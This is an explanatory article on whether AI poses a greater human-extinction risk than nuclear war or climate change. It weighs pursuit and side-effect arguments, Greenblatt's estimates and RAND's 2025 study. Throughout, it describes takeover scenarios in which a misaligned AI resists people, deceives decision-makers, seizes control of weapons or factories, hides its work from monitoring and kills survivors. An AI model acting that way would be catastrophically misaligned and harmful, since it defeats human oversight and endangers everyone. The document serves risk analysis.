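# Whether AI could pose a greater extinction risk than nuclear war or climate change, and whether it could hunt down survivors

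## What the comparison measures

Human extinction from artificial intelligence (AI) is a hypothetical outcome in which AI systems cause the death of every human being. Researchers often compare it with nuclear war, climate change and pandemics, and some think AI is the most likely of these to cause human extinction. The comparison is awkward because scientists have studied nuclear weapons and the climate for decades, whereas the AI scenario mostly concerns systems that nobody has built yet. People also tend to mean different things by the risk, with some referring to the chance of a very large disaster and others to the chance that a disaster leaves nobody alive.

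The comparison reached a wide public on 30 May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, released a one-sentence statement that the world should make it "a global priority" to reduce the risk of extinction from AI, as it should for pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers to whole societies (*AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, 2023). The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic; leaders of Meta did not sign. The statement does not give a probability or rank the risks, and it does not mention climate change, although climate scientists signed it. The release's headline put the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War", which is a stronger claim, because two dangers can both deserve priority even if one is far more likely than the other to kill everyone.

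The argument resurfaced in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic who had earlier worked at OpenAI, resigned and accused the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives". His post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, backed him and put the odds of human extinction within a decade above 10%. Critics thought the case too vague to assess. In the Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026), Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an OpenAI risk council, dismissed the doomsday arguments as "sci-fi", and Coxon conceded that specific scenarios are very difficult to convey.

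People raising the alarm about AI have described different outcomes. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who had just joined its board, wrote that if humans permanently lost control of a superintelligent AI "then most people could die". In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke of "literally everyone on the planet dying, like the last human drawing the last breath". Both outcomes are usually called "doom" in these debates, so a percentage for doom is hard to interpret unless the speaker says which one they mean.

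### Four outcomes that people confuse

*Extinction* means the death of every human being, so a disaster that killed billions but left a few thousand people alive would not count. Some forecasting studies use a looser threshold. According to AISafety.info's *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?*, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament counted fewer than 5,000 survivors as extinction.

*Civilizational collapse* is a large and lasting loss of institutions, industry and technology that leaves people alive. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that a collapse can go on for centuries and still be recoverable, but proposes no numerical threshold for one.

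*Permanent disempowerment* means that humans lose, for good, any meaningful influence over civilization's future. It can begin without a disaster. Sienicki and Sienicki describe how people could hand one decision after another to automated systems, each time for a sensible reason, until the institutions they would need to change course no longer work.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines an *existential catastrophe* as an event that either wipes out the intelligent life that began on Earth before its time or permanently destroys most of what that life could have become. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025) adopts this definition for a review of the field. The term therefore covers both extinction and a collapse from which nobody can recover, but not a collapse that survivors eventually repair.

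Extinction, collapse and disempowerment can each happen without the others. A war could destroy every government and factory but leave farming villages in the southern hemisphere. Civilization would have collapsed, but the species would survive, and the villagers would still decide among themselves what to rebuild. In another scenario, people could be healthy and well fed while their automated systems no longer responded to anything they wanted. They would have lost control of their future without collapse or extinction. Extinction could also come so fast that the power stations were still running when the last person died, with no earlier collapse or gradual loss of control.

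Showing that AI could cause human extinction therefore requires more than showing that it could cause a disaster. Even if an AI could wreck the world economy or seize control of governments, that would not explain why the remaining people would die.

### The chance of a catastrophe and the chance that nobody survives it

The extra step can be written as a multiplication:

**chance of extinction from a threat = chance that the catastrophe happens × chance that nobody survives it**

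In symbols, with C for the catastrophe and E for extinction, this is P(E and C) = P(C) × P(E | C), where the upright bar means "given that". Sienicki and Sienicki write the last term as 1 − Q, where Q is the probability that humanity avoids extinction if the catastrophe happens. The formula is the ordinary multiplication rule of probability, and it does not require C and E to be independent, because P(E | C) is already conditional on the catastrophe.

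Two threats with invented numbers show what the multiplication does:

| Invented threat | Chance of the catastrophe | Chance that nobody survives it | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 1 in 1,000 | 0.02% |
| B | 2% | 1 in 4 | 0.5% |

Threat A is ten times more likely to happen than threat B, but B is 25 times greater as an extinction risk because it is much more likely to leave no survivors if it happens. Two people can therefore agree on every number in the table and still rank A and B in opposite orders, if one ranks by likelihood and the other by extinction risk. The extinction ranking depends heavily on how often B leaves no survivors. If that happened in 1 case out of 100 rather than 1 in 4, B's extinction risk would fall to 0.02%, level with A's. Whether AI outranks nuclear war likewise depends on how often each disaster would leave no survivors, which nobody has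 observed.

Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* guesses that if misaligned AIs seized power, the chance of literal extinction would be around 25%, and about half of the people now living would be expected to die. Redwood Research warns that the notes are speculative and took little effort. The 25% matches the 1 in 4 in the table only by coincidence. Redwood Research also calls it implausible that a takeover would make everyone's death overwhelmingly likely.

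*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) contains an older and slightly more detailed version of this multiplication. It splits extinction into three stages: a disaster starts, it grows to global scale, and it reaches everyone. The matching defences are prevention, response and resilience. The chance of a global catastrophe combines the first two stages, and the chance of no survivors is the third. Halving either chance halves the extinction risk, so a shelter or a food reserve can in principle reduce that risk as much as a treaty.

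An existential outcome might arrive without a catastrophe, as gradual disempowerment would. Sienicki and Sienicki add a separate term for such cases rather than assume that their probability is zero. Hubinger's figure covers ten years, while estimates for other threats often cover a century, so the two cannot be compared directly. A 10% chance in each of ten successive decades would compound to about 65% over the century.

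Threats can also overlap. If an AI provoked a nuclear war, one analyst might attribute the deaths to AI and another to nuclear weapons. Herbert Lin, a Stanford researcher on the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' Science and Security Board, grants that AI amplifies nuclear danger but told Scripps News that the material risk still lies with the weapons. Either way of counting is defensible if the same war is not counted under both threats.

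### The survivor gap

The *survivor gap* is the difference between a catastrophe that kills most people and one that kills everyone. It is very large in practice, even though it looks small as a percentage. Of the roughly 8.3 billion people alive, 830,000 would survive a disaster that killed 99.99%. About 8,300 would survive one that killed 99.9999%, still too many to count as extinction even under the tournament's looser threshold. The people hardest to reach would be over-represented among the survivors.

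In his review, ÓhÉigeartaigh writes that to cause extinction, a catastrophe would have to eliminate virtually all humans across the very wide range of environments they inhabit, and leave any survivors unable to feed themselves or have children. Humanity would also have to fail to learn about the threat and respond to it. He considers nuclear war unlikely to cause extinction directly, and says that total extinction "remains a very high bar" even for several disasters in combination.

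Whether the gap matters morally is a separate dispute. The philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: no catastrophe, one that kills nearly everyone, and one that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the second and third was greater than the difference between the first and second, because only extinction destroys the whole human future. He expected most people to think the opposite.

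Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, put a version of this to the public, with 80% dead as the middle case. Participants first ranked the three outcomes, and those who ranked them in the expected order were then asked which difference was greater. In a British sample, only 50 of 213 people (23%) chose the step from 80% dead to 100% dead. The share was 50% in a group reminded of the long-term consequences, and 77% in a group told that survivors would go on to a very long and happy future. The figures from an American sample were lower but in the same order. The researchers conclude that people who do not find extinction uniquely bad are thinking mainly of the immediate deaths.

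That preference is coherent, and it changes the ranking. Continuing with invented numbers, suppose threat A kills half of humanity whenever it happens. Its expected toll is then about 10% of everyone alive. Threat B has only a 2% chance of happening, so its expected toll cannot exceed 2% even if it always kills everyone. Even if they agreed on all the facts, someone who cares mainly about people alive now would work on threat A first, while someone who shares Parfit's view might well choose threat B.

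### The AI scenario and three positions on it

The AI version of threat B may involve a *misaligned AI*, a system that pursues goals its makers and users did not intend. Extra resources and continued operation are useful for many goals, so a capable system might seek them and resist people who stood in the way, even if it did not hate anyone. Misuse is a different problem, in which the system does what a malicious person wants.

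A *takeover* happens when an AI, or several acting together, gains decisive power that humans cannot take back. Redwood Research excludes power that an AI acquires through payment or trade with humans, as long as it largely keeps its side of the bargain. A takeover would be a form of permanent disempowerment from the day it succeeded. The survivor gap concerns whether it would then lead to extinction.

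The most severe scenarios generally assume a *superintelligence*, a hypothetical AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who takes the danger seriously, stressed in Prothom Alo's *Doomsday tech* (2026) that these existential fears are not about current systems.

Three positions dominate the argument over whether AI belongs at the top of the list:

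- AI is the greater extinction risk because a superintelligence that had won a conflict would still be there afterwards, able to pursue the survivors or, as *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?* argues, to make the Earth uninhabitable as a side effect of its own industrial growth.
- Humanity is too numerous and scattered for an AI to wipe out easily, a view that Vermeer, in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), defends, and some who share it add that intelligence achieves little without material power, meaning command of energy, factories, robots, weapons, territory and people who obey.
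- Dangers that already exist should come first, as the computer scientist Oren Etzioni suggested to Broad and Metz, in *AI could possibly end humanity but how are humans supposed to process* (2026), when he said "We are very far away" from an AI that escapes and kills millions, and that he would worry about an escaped virus instead.

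## The case that AI is the greater risk because it could pursue survivors

People who rank AI as the greatest extinction risk do not have to claim that a takeover would kill everyone at once. They can accept that some people would live through it and argue that those people would die later, because the AI would still be there. This is a claim about the second number in the multiplication, the chance that nobody survives, and it puts that chance much higher for an AI takeover than for a war or a hotter climate. In full, the pursuit argument has five premises:

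1. A misaligned AI gains decisive power over humanity.
2. Some people survive the takeover, in hiding or in remote places.
3. The AI can notice survivors, plan how to reach them and try again if an attempt fails, which a blast, a famine or a warmer climate cannot do.
4. The AI has no deadline.
5. The AI has a reason to kill the survivors, and that reason lasts as long as the search does.

If all five are true, surviving the first blow gives no lasting safety.

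This argument allows for some survivors, and the outlook would be worse without them. An AI's lack of a deadline matters only if it can also respond to what survivors do. Warming can also last for centuries, but it does not follow people who move to a cooler valley. Soot from burning cities eventually falls out of the sky, and conditions for survivors then improve from year to year. Conditions might not improve if a hostile AI were still searching for them.

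As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a hidden group has a 5% chance of being discovered each year, independently of other years. Its chance of staying hidden is 7.7% over fifty years and 0.6% over a century. Of a thousand such groups, about six would be left after a century and probably none after two. In general, a group with a yearly chance *p* of discovery has a chance of (1 − *p*)ⁿ of staying hidden for *n* years. As long as *p* stays the same, this approaches zero as *n* grows, however small *p* is.

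But *p* could fall towards zero if the AI lost interest in the survivors or watched them without harming them, and some groups could then last indefinitely. The calculation also leaves out births. With these numbers, groups that split and scattered more often than once in twenty years would multiply faster than the AI found them.

The conclusion therefore depends mainly on whether an AI would have decisive power, the ability to find people, and a motive to pursue them. How it would gain physical power and whether it could find people in hiding are largely practical questions. Motive is harder to investigate because it depends on the goals of a system that does not exist yet.

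Arguments for the first premise often don't cover survivors. AI Impacts' *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk* gives one in four steps: people will very likely build some advanced AI systems to pursue goals, those goals may tend to be bad, the systems will likely have the power to achieve them against human will, and so the future may go against long-run human welfare. Someone could accept all four steps and still expect people to survive. Another argument on the list compares AI with humans, who came to dominate other animals, and drove some extinct, mainly because they were more intelligent. The list includes the objection that insects are everywhere although they are not very intelligent. This is relevant to survivors because a species can have no control over the world and still be hard to eradicate.

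The clearest published example of pursuit is the "race" ending of AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and co-authors released in 2025. A misaligned AI that already dominates the economy covers more and more land with factories and comes to see the remaining people as an impediment. It kills almost all of them, and its drones then kill the few survivors in places such as bunkers and submarines. The scenario describes how events might go and is not evidence that they would. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objected in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that doom by this route is "far from the slam-dunk that the scenario describes". He asked what would happen if both sides had powerful AI instead of only one.

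### How Yudkowsky and Soares argue for extinction

The best-known argument that AI could cause human extinction is the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) by Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. According to Hiscott (2025) in *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, its central claim is that people will by default lose control of any superhuman AI they build. The book also tells a detailed story of extinction, but Yudkowsky and Soares write in *Resources for Part II* of their online supplement that the story "isn't a prediction" and that the future could go in many other ways.

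Their argument starts from how companies make AI systems. Developers train a very large network by adjusting it until its outputs score well, rather than writing its behavior line by line, and they do not understand what is going on inside the result. In Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), Soares compared this with evolution, which gave humans a taste for sugar and fat that once kept them healthy and later led them to invent fast food. An AI that behaves well in training may care about people, or it may care about something else that leads to the same behavior for now. Soares pointed out that the AI would behave well in either case, so its good behavior does not help to show which is true. He thinks odd failures, such as chatbots that encourage a user's delusions, are better evidence, and that they suggest drives nobody intended.

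Pursuit plays only a small part in this reasoning. Soares told Clearer Thinking that if AIs did not care about people at all and used the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect". On this view, a powerful AI could kill the survivors without regarding them as a threat.

### Whether a victorious AI would bother

One objection to the pursuit argument is that an AI that had won would have no reason to go after survivors, since a few thousand people on remote islands could not threaten it and looking for them would use up resources. *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?* concedes that an AI might not go out of its way to target such people, at least as long as they did not start rebuilding civilization.

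The usual argument for why an AI would pursue survivors is that they might threaten it or build a second AI. Soares asks in *But why would the AI kill us?*, "Why leave clever antagonists at your rear?", and mentions that an AI might act early to prevent people from creating other AIs. If humanity had built one superintelligence, it could build another, which might compete with the first for resources. One commenter on the Redwood Research notes argued that an AI only a little smarter than humanity as a whole would face threats from missiles, sabotage and competing AIs, so removing people would simplify every later step of its plan.

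Ryan Greenblatt, the researcher who wrote those notes, answered that human coups are surprisingly bloodless and that avoiding bloodshed is often the best strategy for the plotters. Mass killing is risky while people can still fight back, and an AI could build up its power gradually instead. He gave the example of AI 2027, a story in which, by the time the AI kills people, doing so makes almost no difference to its chances of taking over. Another commenter thought the comparison with coups fails because coup leaders want a population to rule and an AI would not.

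Greenblatt also asked how much an AI would gain by killing 90% of people instead of 30%. The gain from killing the last few survivors looks smaller still. A country with chip factories and trained engineers could build a rival AI, but a few hundred people living on fish and root crops could not do so for generations. An AI could also watch them to be certain. Fear of rivals therefore gives an AI a good reason to destroy every industrial society, but a much weaker reason to kill everyone.

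An AI that controlled all of the planet's industry would probably have the resources to hunt down a few thousand people, but it could also leave them alone. If either choice took almost none of its resources, a very slight reason could decide between them. The survivors' fate would then depend largely on what slight reasons the AI had and on what it was doing to the planet in the meantime.

### Death as a side effect

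In the side-effects argument, the AI kills the survivors of its takeover without looking for them, by expanding its industry until Earth can no longer support people or the rest of the biosphere. According to *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?*, a superintelligence in uncontested control could grow its industrial base exponentially, with much shorter doubling times than people are used to. It might cover the surface with datacenters, power plants and factories, scorch it with waste heat, or take the planets apart for raw materials. Blast radius limits the damage from a nuclear explosion and immunity can limit a pandemic, but this growth would stop only when the AI ran short of matter and energy in the solar system.

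Waste heat is a good example because the physics is simple. Humanity uses energy at a rate of roughly 20 terawatts, and nearly all of it ends up as heat. The Earth absorbs roughly 120,000 terawatts of sunlight, so energy use would have to double between twelve and thirteen times to match it. AI 2027 puts the doubling time of the human economy at about twenty years and guesses that an autonomous robot economy might at first double in about a year. If energy use grew as fast as the economy, it would match the sunlight after about 250 years at the human pace and in less than thirteen at the robot pace. The heat would kill people well before that point. This assumes that the extra energy comes from a source such as nuclear fusion, not from sunlight that was already reaching the ground, and that the AI does not move its heavy industry into space first.

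Critch and Tsimerman (2025) describe a slower version in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*. They sort scenarios by whether anyone intended to kill and, if so, whether it was states, institutions, individuals or an AI. In their unintentional scenario, robots gradually become most of the world's workers, consumers and voters. Covering farmland with solar panels becomes more profitable than growing food on it, and pollution that does not harm machines builds up in some regions. People no longer have the money or the votes to stop any of this. The machines kill some people who protest violently, but most of those who remain die of hunger or other side effects of the machine economy.

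Even this scenario stops short of extinction. Critch and Tsimerman define omnicide as the killing of all or almost all humans, and their story ends with most of the remaining people dead. A group of foragers on a coast of no use to the machines might outlive everyone else. They would die too only if the growth continued until it changed the planet's air, oceans or temperature.

The pursuit argument would fail if hidden people were too hard to find or if an AI had no interest in killing them. Neither would affect the side-effects argument, because a good hiding place does not protect anyone from a change in the atmosphere. That argument would fail if the AI stopped growing early, moved its industry off the planet, or took steps to protect people.

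The side-effects argument also changes the comparison with climate change. An AI that made the planet unlivable as a side effect would be much more like extreme warming than like an enemy. It would be worse than the warming people cause today because the damage could go much further and survivors could not stop it.

### Whether it might spare people

Supporters of both arguments can add that an indifferent system has no reason to spare anyone. Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?* considers horses, which are no longer economically useful but still exist because some humans care about them and enjoy having them. Soares agrees that an AI that felt this way about people, and preferred them to whatever else it could make from the same matter, would not kill them. He thinks nobody knows how to build such an AI, and that researchers are not on track to find out.

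In the Redwood Research notes, Greenblatt agrees that an AI with all the power and no motive to keep people alive would end up killing everyone, probably through industrial growth. But he doubts that the motive would be completely absent, and thinks a very weak one might be enough because sparing people would take so few of the AI's resources. The AI could expand at full speed until it was able to build shelters, then build them and move people in before finishing the expansion. Greenblatt expects this to delay the expansion by less than a year, and probably by less than a month.

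An AI that wants to use as much of the universe as it can loses resources by delaying, because distant galaxies keep moving out of reach. Greenblatt estimates this loss at well under a billionth of everything the AI could eventually control. Preserving the Earth as well would increase the loss, perhaps delaying the AI by up to three years, but he thinks the loss would probably still be less than a billionth.

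If the AI used shelters to protect people, hiding could be a disadvantage. It would have to find them first, so those who had hidden best might die when the environment collapsed.

One commenter on the Redwood Research notes objected that a billionth of the reachable universe might still be a galaxy of a hundred billion stars. A shopper who likes peaches far more than apples spends the whole budget on peaches, rather than setting aside 1% for apples. An AI that slightly liked having humans around might likewise always find a better use for the galaxy.

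An AI would spare people if it valued their survival more than the resources it would have to give up to spare them. Greenblatt thinks of that value as a share of everything the AI could eventually use, so an AI willing to give up a millionth of its resources would always be willing to give up a billionth. The commenter thinks of the value as a fixed amount. Since the AI's eventual resources are enormous, even a tiny fraction of them would then be worth far more to it than people's survival, and it would let people die even though it would prefer, other things being equal, to keep them alive.

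Another commenter estimated how much computation the AI would give up by sparing one person. At a plausible limit for computing technology, the matter needed to keep that person in minimal comfort could do as much computation in one second as all of today's computers do in about three billion years. Greenblatt replied by asking whether humans who came across aliens would destroy them to turn their planet into computers. He thinks respect for existing creatures is fairly natural for a mind, although not guaranteed. His critics answered that he was generalizing from humans, the only example anyone has.

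In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another part of their supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares reject the hope that an AI would care slightly about people. They doubt that an AI would pick up such a preference from its training, and they argue that its other preferences would distort this one even if it did. They call caring about people in the right way "a small, narrow target". People who value nature might still remove mosquitoes that kill children, and an AI that valued people might likewise edit them into something it preferred. It might also decide that nearly all living things count equally and build a paradise for nematode worms, because they are the most numerous animals.

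This argument gives more reason to doubt a good future than to doubt human survival. Several of the outcomes Yudkowsky and Soares list leave people alive, for instance in a small habitable world where an AI steers their development. That would be an existential catastrophe but not extinction. Yudkowsky and Soares stress that these outcomes are examples, not predictions, and that they do not really expect events to start down this path.

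### Whether people could bargain for their lives

Some writers hope people could make a deal with a misaligned AI while it is still weak. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* describes a proposal to offer such a system money or computing power in exchange for honest work or for revealing that it is misaligned. The philosopher Will MacAskill has suggested a misaligned model might prefer a deal to an attempted takeover. Such deals could make a takeover less likely, but they would do little for people already hiding after one.

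A deal to protect people would require the AI to promise, while it was weak, to look after them once it was strong. In *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the AI would probably not value keeping promises for its own sake. They add in *Can't we make the AI promise to be friendly?* that people cannot tell an AI that will honor a deal from one that will not, so people would offer both the same terms. An AI with other goals would therefore gain nothing by keeping its side.

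Greenblatt suggests that an AI might keep humans alive because it expects to meet aliens who would reward it for doing so. It could also engage in *acausal trade*, in which two parties that cannot communicate each do something the other wants because each predicts that the other will reciprocate. In the Redwood Research comments, he tentatively estimated that these kinds of trade account for about 60% of the chance that an AI would have some motive to spare people, and the AI's own preferences for the other 40%.

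The commenters were much less hopeful. One put the chance that an AI would care "even a little bit" at no more than 10–15%, and attributed most of that to trade with aliens. Another pointed out that distant buyers might prefer a stored copy of humanity to a living population. Nobody has observed alien buyers or trades between parties that never meet, so the larger part of Greenblatt's case for a motive has the least evidence.

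### Greenblatt's estimates

Greenblatt estimated three causes of death separately to reach the Redwood Research figures given earlier, a 25% chance of extinction and about half of people dead.

He begins with industrial growth. He gives an 85% chance that the AI would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, and a 20% chance that a small motive would not be enough. It might not be enough because the AI is too impatient to accept even a month's delay, because several AIs are in a race and none can risk slowing down, or because the AI never acts on such a minor priority. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.8 gives a chance of about 70% that a small motive exists and is sufficient. People's odds improve a little because the motive might be large, which he considers 30% likely, or the AI might not want to grow quickly.

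The second cause is an AI whose goals include killing people, or changing them so much that it amounts to killing them. Training data contains a lot about humans, so a misaligned AI might end up with odd preferences about them in particular. Greenblatt thinks this is unlikely.

The third is the takeover itself, including failed attempts along the way. An AI might kill large numbers of people to win or to hold on to power, and he thinks this is more likely if the AI is relatively weak.

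| Cause of death | Chance of extinction | Wider toll |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial growth | 15% | 25% chance that a high fraction of people die |
| An AI that wants people dead | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |
| The takeover itself, if industrial growth does not cause extinction | 5% | About 25% of people die on average |

The chances of extinction add up to 24%, which he rounds to 25%. In the other 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die. That adds roughly another quarter of the population, bringing the expected toll to about half.

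Most of the extinction risk in this estimate comes from industrial growth, which involves no search for survivors. The two causes that involve deliberate killing contribute about 9 percentage points, and only some of that would come from hunting people who survived the initial attack. If Greenblatt is roughly right, proving that hidden people could never be found would rule out less than half of the risk.

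His definitions are broader than usual in some respects. He counts people as dead if an AI scans their brains and keeps only a digital copy, unless they would accept this after thinking it over. He also counts people as dead if an AI alters them so drastically, without their informed consent, that they are no longer the same people. His 25% could include some futures in which living descendants of today's humans still exist, but in a form that no one alive today would want. He counts extinction only if it results from the takeover and happens within 300 years of it.

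Greenblatt later became somewhat less optimistic. In the Redwood Research comments, he raised his estimate of the chance that industrial growth kills most people to about 35%, and put the chance of something effectively like extinction at about 25%. If the 25% also refers only to industrial growth, it replaces the 15% in the table, and his total would be about a third.

The result depends heavily on how likely the motive is. If the chance of a small motive were 15% (the upper end of the skeptical commenter's range) instead of 85%, the chance that such a motive exists and is sufficient would fall from about 70% to 12%. Industrial growth would then kill everyone in most cases, unless the AI did not want to grow or moved off the planet first. Greenblatt and his critics largely agree about what an indifferent AI would do, but they disagree about how likely an AI is to be completely indifferent,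 and nobody can measure that in a system that does not exist. One reader doubted that anyone knows enough to give a number.

Whether AI ranks above nuclear war depends less on the pursuit argument than the estimate of AI's extinction risk does. Suppose nuclear war were certain to happen this century and left no survivors in 1 case out of 1,000, the figure invented earlier for threat A. Its extinction risk would be 0.1%. If an AI takeover killed everyone in a quarter of cases, a 0.4% chance of takeover would carry the same risk. If it killed everyone in a tenth of cases, the chance would have to be 1%. Someone who thinks a takeover this century is more than 1% likely could therefore rank AI higher while rejecting most of the pursuit argument, unless nuclear war is much more likely to kill the last survivors than these numbers assume.

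## The case that humanity is too numerous and scattered to wipe out

Greenblatt and his critics disagree about whether an AI in full control would let people live, but they mostly assume it could kill everyone. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American institute known for its Cold War work on nuclear strategy, examined whether an AI could do this and set aside its motive. They published their findings in May 2025 as *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon, 2025).

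### What RAND set out to test

The team, made up of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician, tried to disprove their starting hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat to humanity". Vermeer, the scientist, explains that they thought humans were too adaptable, plentiful and dispersed for an AI to kill them all "with any tools hypothetically at its disposal". A global catastrophe or the collapse of society did not count as a refutation.

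The researchers asked only whether an AI could succeed, not whether it would try. Vermeer says they doubted that policymakers could do much with forecasts, which often put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 between 0 and 10%. Their approach usefully avoids the argument about an AI's goals. If an AI that tried its hardest to kill everyone would still fail, it would hardly matter how likely an AI is to try.

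However, the word "conclusively" makes the hypothesis hard to refute. A scenario with a serious chance of ending in extinction would not refute it, because a serious chance is not a conclusive threat. Engineers who could not prove that a bridge would fall might still think it had a 10% chance of falling, and few people would want to drive over it. So even if the hypothesis passed every test, AI could still be a large extinction risk.

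### Nuclear weapons, disease and the atmosphere

RAND examined three dangers that people commonly regard as existential: nuclear war, pandemics and changes to the climate.

According to RAND, an AI could cause nuclear war in three ways. A government could give it a role in decisions about nuclear weapons, it could deceive the people who make those decisions, or it could gain unauthorized control of the systems involved. The researchers judged that none of this could happen now because the safeguards are strict. But the Los Angeles Times reports that they said this could change if AI became part of the decision chain or broke into these systems.

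Their other reason for doubting this route does not depend on safeguards. Vermeer writes that even if an AI launched all of the more than 12,000 warheads held by nine countries, the blasts, fallout and nuclear winter would most likely leave survivors. People live on every continent and outnumber warheads by almost 700,000 to one. There are also too few warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland, and burning the areas with the most fuel would produce less ash than the impact that wiped out the dinosaurs. The dinosaur comparison is limited evidence, because less ash might still be enough to starve everyone. Climate and famine models test that possibility more directly. RAND found "no plausible way for AI to overcome existing constraints to cause extinction" with nuclear weapons.

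The researchers were less confident about disease. Natural plagues have never come close to ending the species, but Vermeer says the team considered an engineered pandemic a plausible extinction threat because it could probably kill nearly everyone it infected. The main obstacle was that some communities would isolate themselves once they understood what was happening, and an AI would have to reach them or kill them another way. RAND could not determine whether extinction by this route was likely, and wrote that it "cannot rule out the possibility".

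Vermeer writes that an AI could not cause extinction by speeding up ordinary warming, because people would move to places that were still habitable, at the poles if necessary. But deliberately altering the atmosphere on a large scale could leave nowhere habitable. RAND's researchers called this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", although they said it was unclear what part AI would play. Anyone attempting it would need a great deal of industrial capacity and would have to hide the work from international monitoring.

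RAND therefore came close to ruling out one route, left another undecided and found a third that might refute its hypothesis. Some press coverage has made the result sound more reassuring. The Los Angeles Times column *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) reported that the researchers acknowledged extinction threats could not be ruled out "but they thought they probably should be". RAND's conclusions on disease and the atmosphere don't support that reading.

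The argument from numbers fails for the third route. A large, scattered population is well protected against anything that has to be aimed at people or passed between them, but not against a change in the atmosphere. ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks some potential catastrophes are so large that humans could not currently avoid or defend against them. If someone tried to alter the atmosphere, people's safety would depend on noticing the attempt in time and being able to stop it.

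### What 99.99% lethality would leave

Vermeer points out that even a disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave about 830,000 people, and he thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. If "a few thousand" means 3,000, there would be about 277 times as many survivors as needed. To leave only 3,000, the disease would have to kill about 99.99996% of humanity.

This calculation assumes that the disease reaches everybody. If *N* is the world's population, *u* the share of people it never reaches and *k* the share it kills among those it does reach, then

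**survivors = *N* × [*u* + (1 − *u*)(1 − *k*)]**

With 8.3 billion people, the formula gives these results:

| Share of people the disease never reaches | Survivors if it kills 99.99% of the rest | Survivors if it kills all of the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 830,000 | 0 |
| 1 in a million | 838,300 | 8,300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 1.7 million | 830,000 |
| 1 in 100 | about 84 million | 83 million |

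If one person in a hundred avoids infection, the number of survivors is almost the same whether the disease kills 99.99% of the others or all of them. A disease that killed everyone it infected would still leave 8,300 people alive if it missed one person in a million. This is why RAND's doubts that a pandemic could wipe out humanity centered on communities that isolate themselves.

How the survivors are distributed also matters. If one person in 10,000 survived at random, a city of a million people would have about a hundred survivors and most villages would have none. Many survivors would be alone and might never find one another. A community that had isolated itself in time would still have its families, tools and skills. A few thousand people on a handful of islands might therefore have better prospects than 830,000 strangers scattered across the world.

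Recovery would be slow in either case. A population of 3,000 that grew by 1% a year would need about 1,500 years to reach today's numbers, and a bad harvest or an epidemic could wipe it out in the early generations, while it was still small. RAND warned that there could be "a high risk of extinction even with a viable surviving human population", because a small population is much more vulnerable to the next disaster.

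The calculation also covers only a single attack. RAND acknowledged that "a capable adversarial actor might choose to employ multiple methods together", in which case no single method would have to kill nearly everyone. A pandemic that left 830,000 people alive would not cause extinction, but an AI that was still operating afterwards would have far fewer people left to kill.

### The four things an AI would need

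RAND concluded that an AI would need four things to cause extinction by any of these routes:

1. The objective of causing human extinction.
2. Control of the key physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or factories.
3. The ability to persuade or deceive people into helping it, and to hide what it was doing.
4. The ability to keep going without people to maintain it.

Vermeer says an AI that lacked any one of these would fail.

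The fourth matters most for the survivors. If a pandemic killed most people, it would also kill most of the people who run power stations, repair cables and replace broken parts in datacenters. RAND expected that the infrastructure AI now depends on "would almost certainly shut down". An AI would then still have to hunt down the communities that had isolated themselves. If it had lost its electricity by then, it could not do this, and they would survive.

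RAND's researchers agree with supporters of the pursuit argument that an AI would have to go after the survivors to cause extinction. The supporters see an AI's persistence as an advantage over bombs and famines, but the researchers think the AI would first have to make sure it could keep running without people. An AI that killed people before it could replace their labor would lose its supply of power and spare parts. An AI that understood this would wait, and how long would depend on progress in robotics and energy.

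A list of four requirements can make extinction look less likely than it is, because the requirements are probably not independent. An AI capable enough to take control of factories and weapons would probably also be good at deceiving people, and better than most AIs at keeping its own machines running. Suppose, with invented figures, that an AI had a 50% chance of meeting each requirement. Its chance of meeting all four would be about 6% if they were independent, but 50% if they always came together. Vermeer thinks it plausible that someone could create an AI that meets all four, "perhaps even unintentionally".

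The first requirement is the most open to dispute. RAND wrote that extinction "would not be a plausible outcome unless an actor was intentionally seeking that outcome". That conclusion covers only the three scenarios RAND examined, each of which needs a deliberate and sustained effort. It does not cover an AI that kills people as a side effect of expanding its industry, which is the source of most of the extinction risk in Greenblatt's estimate.

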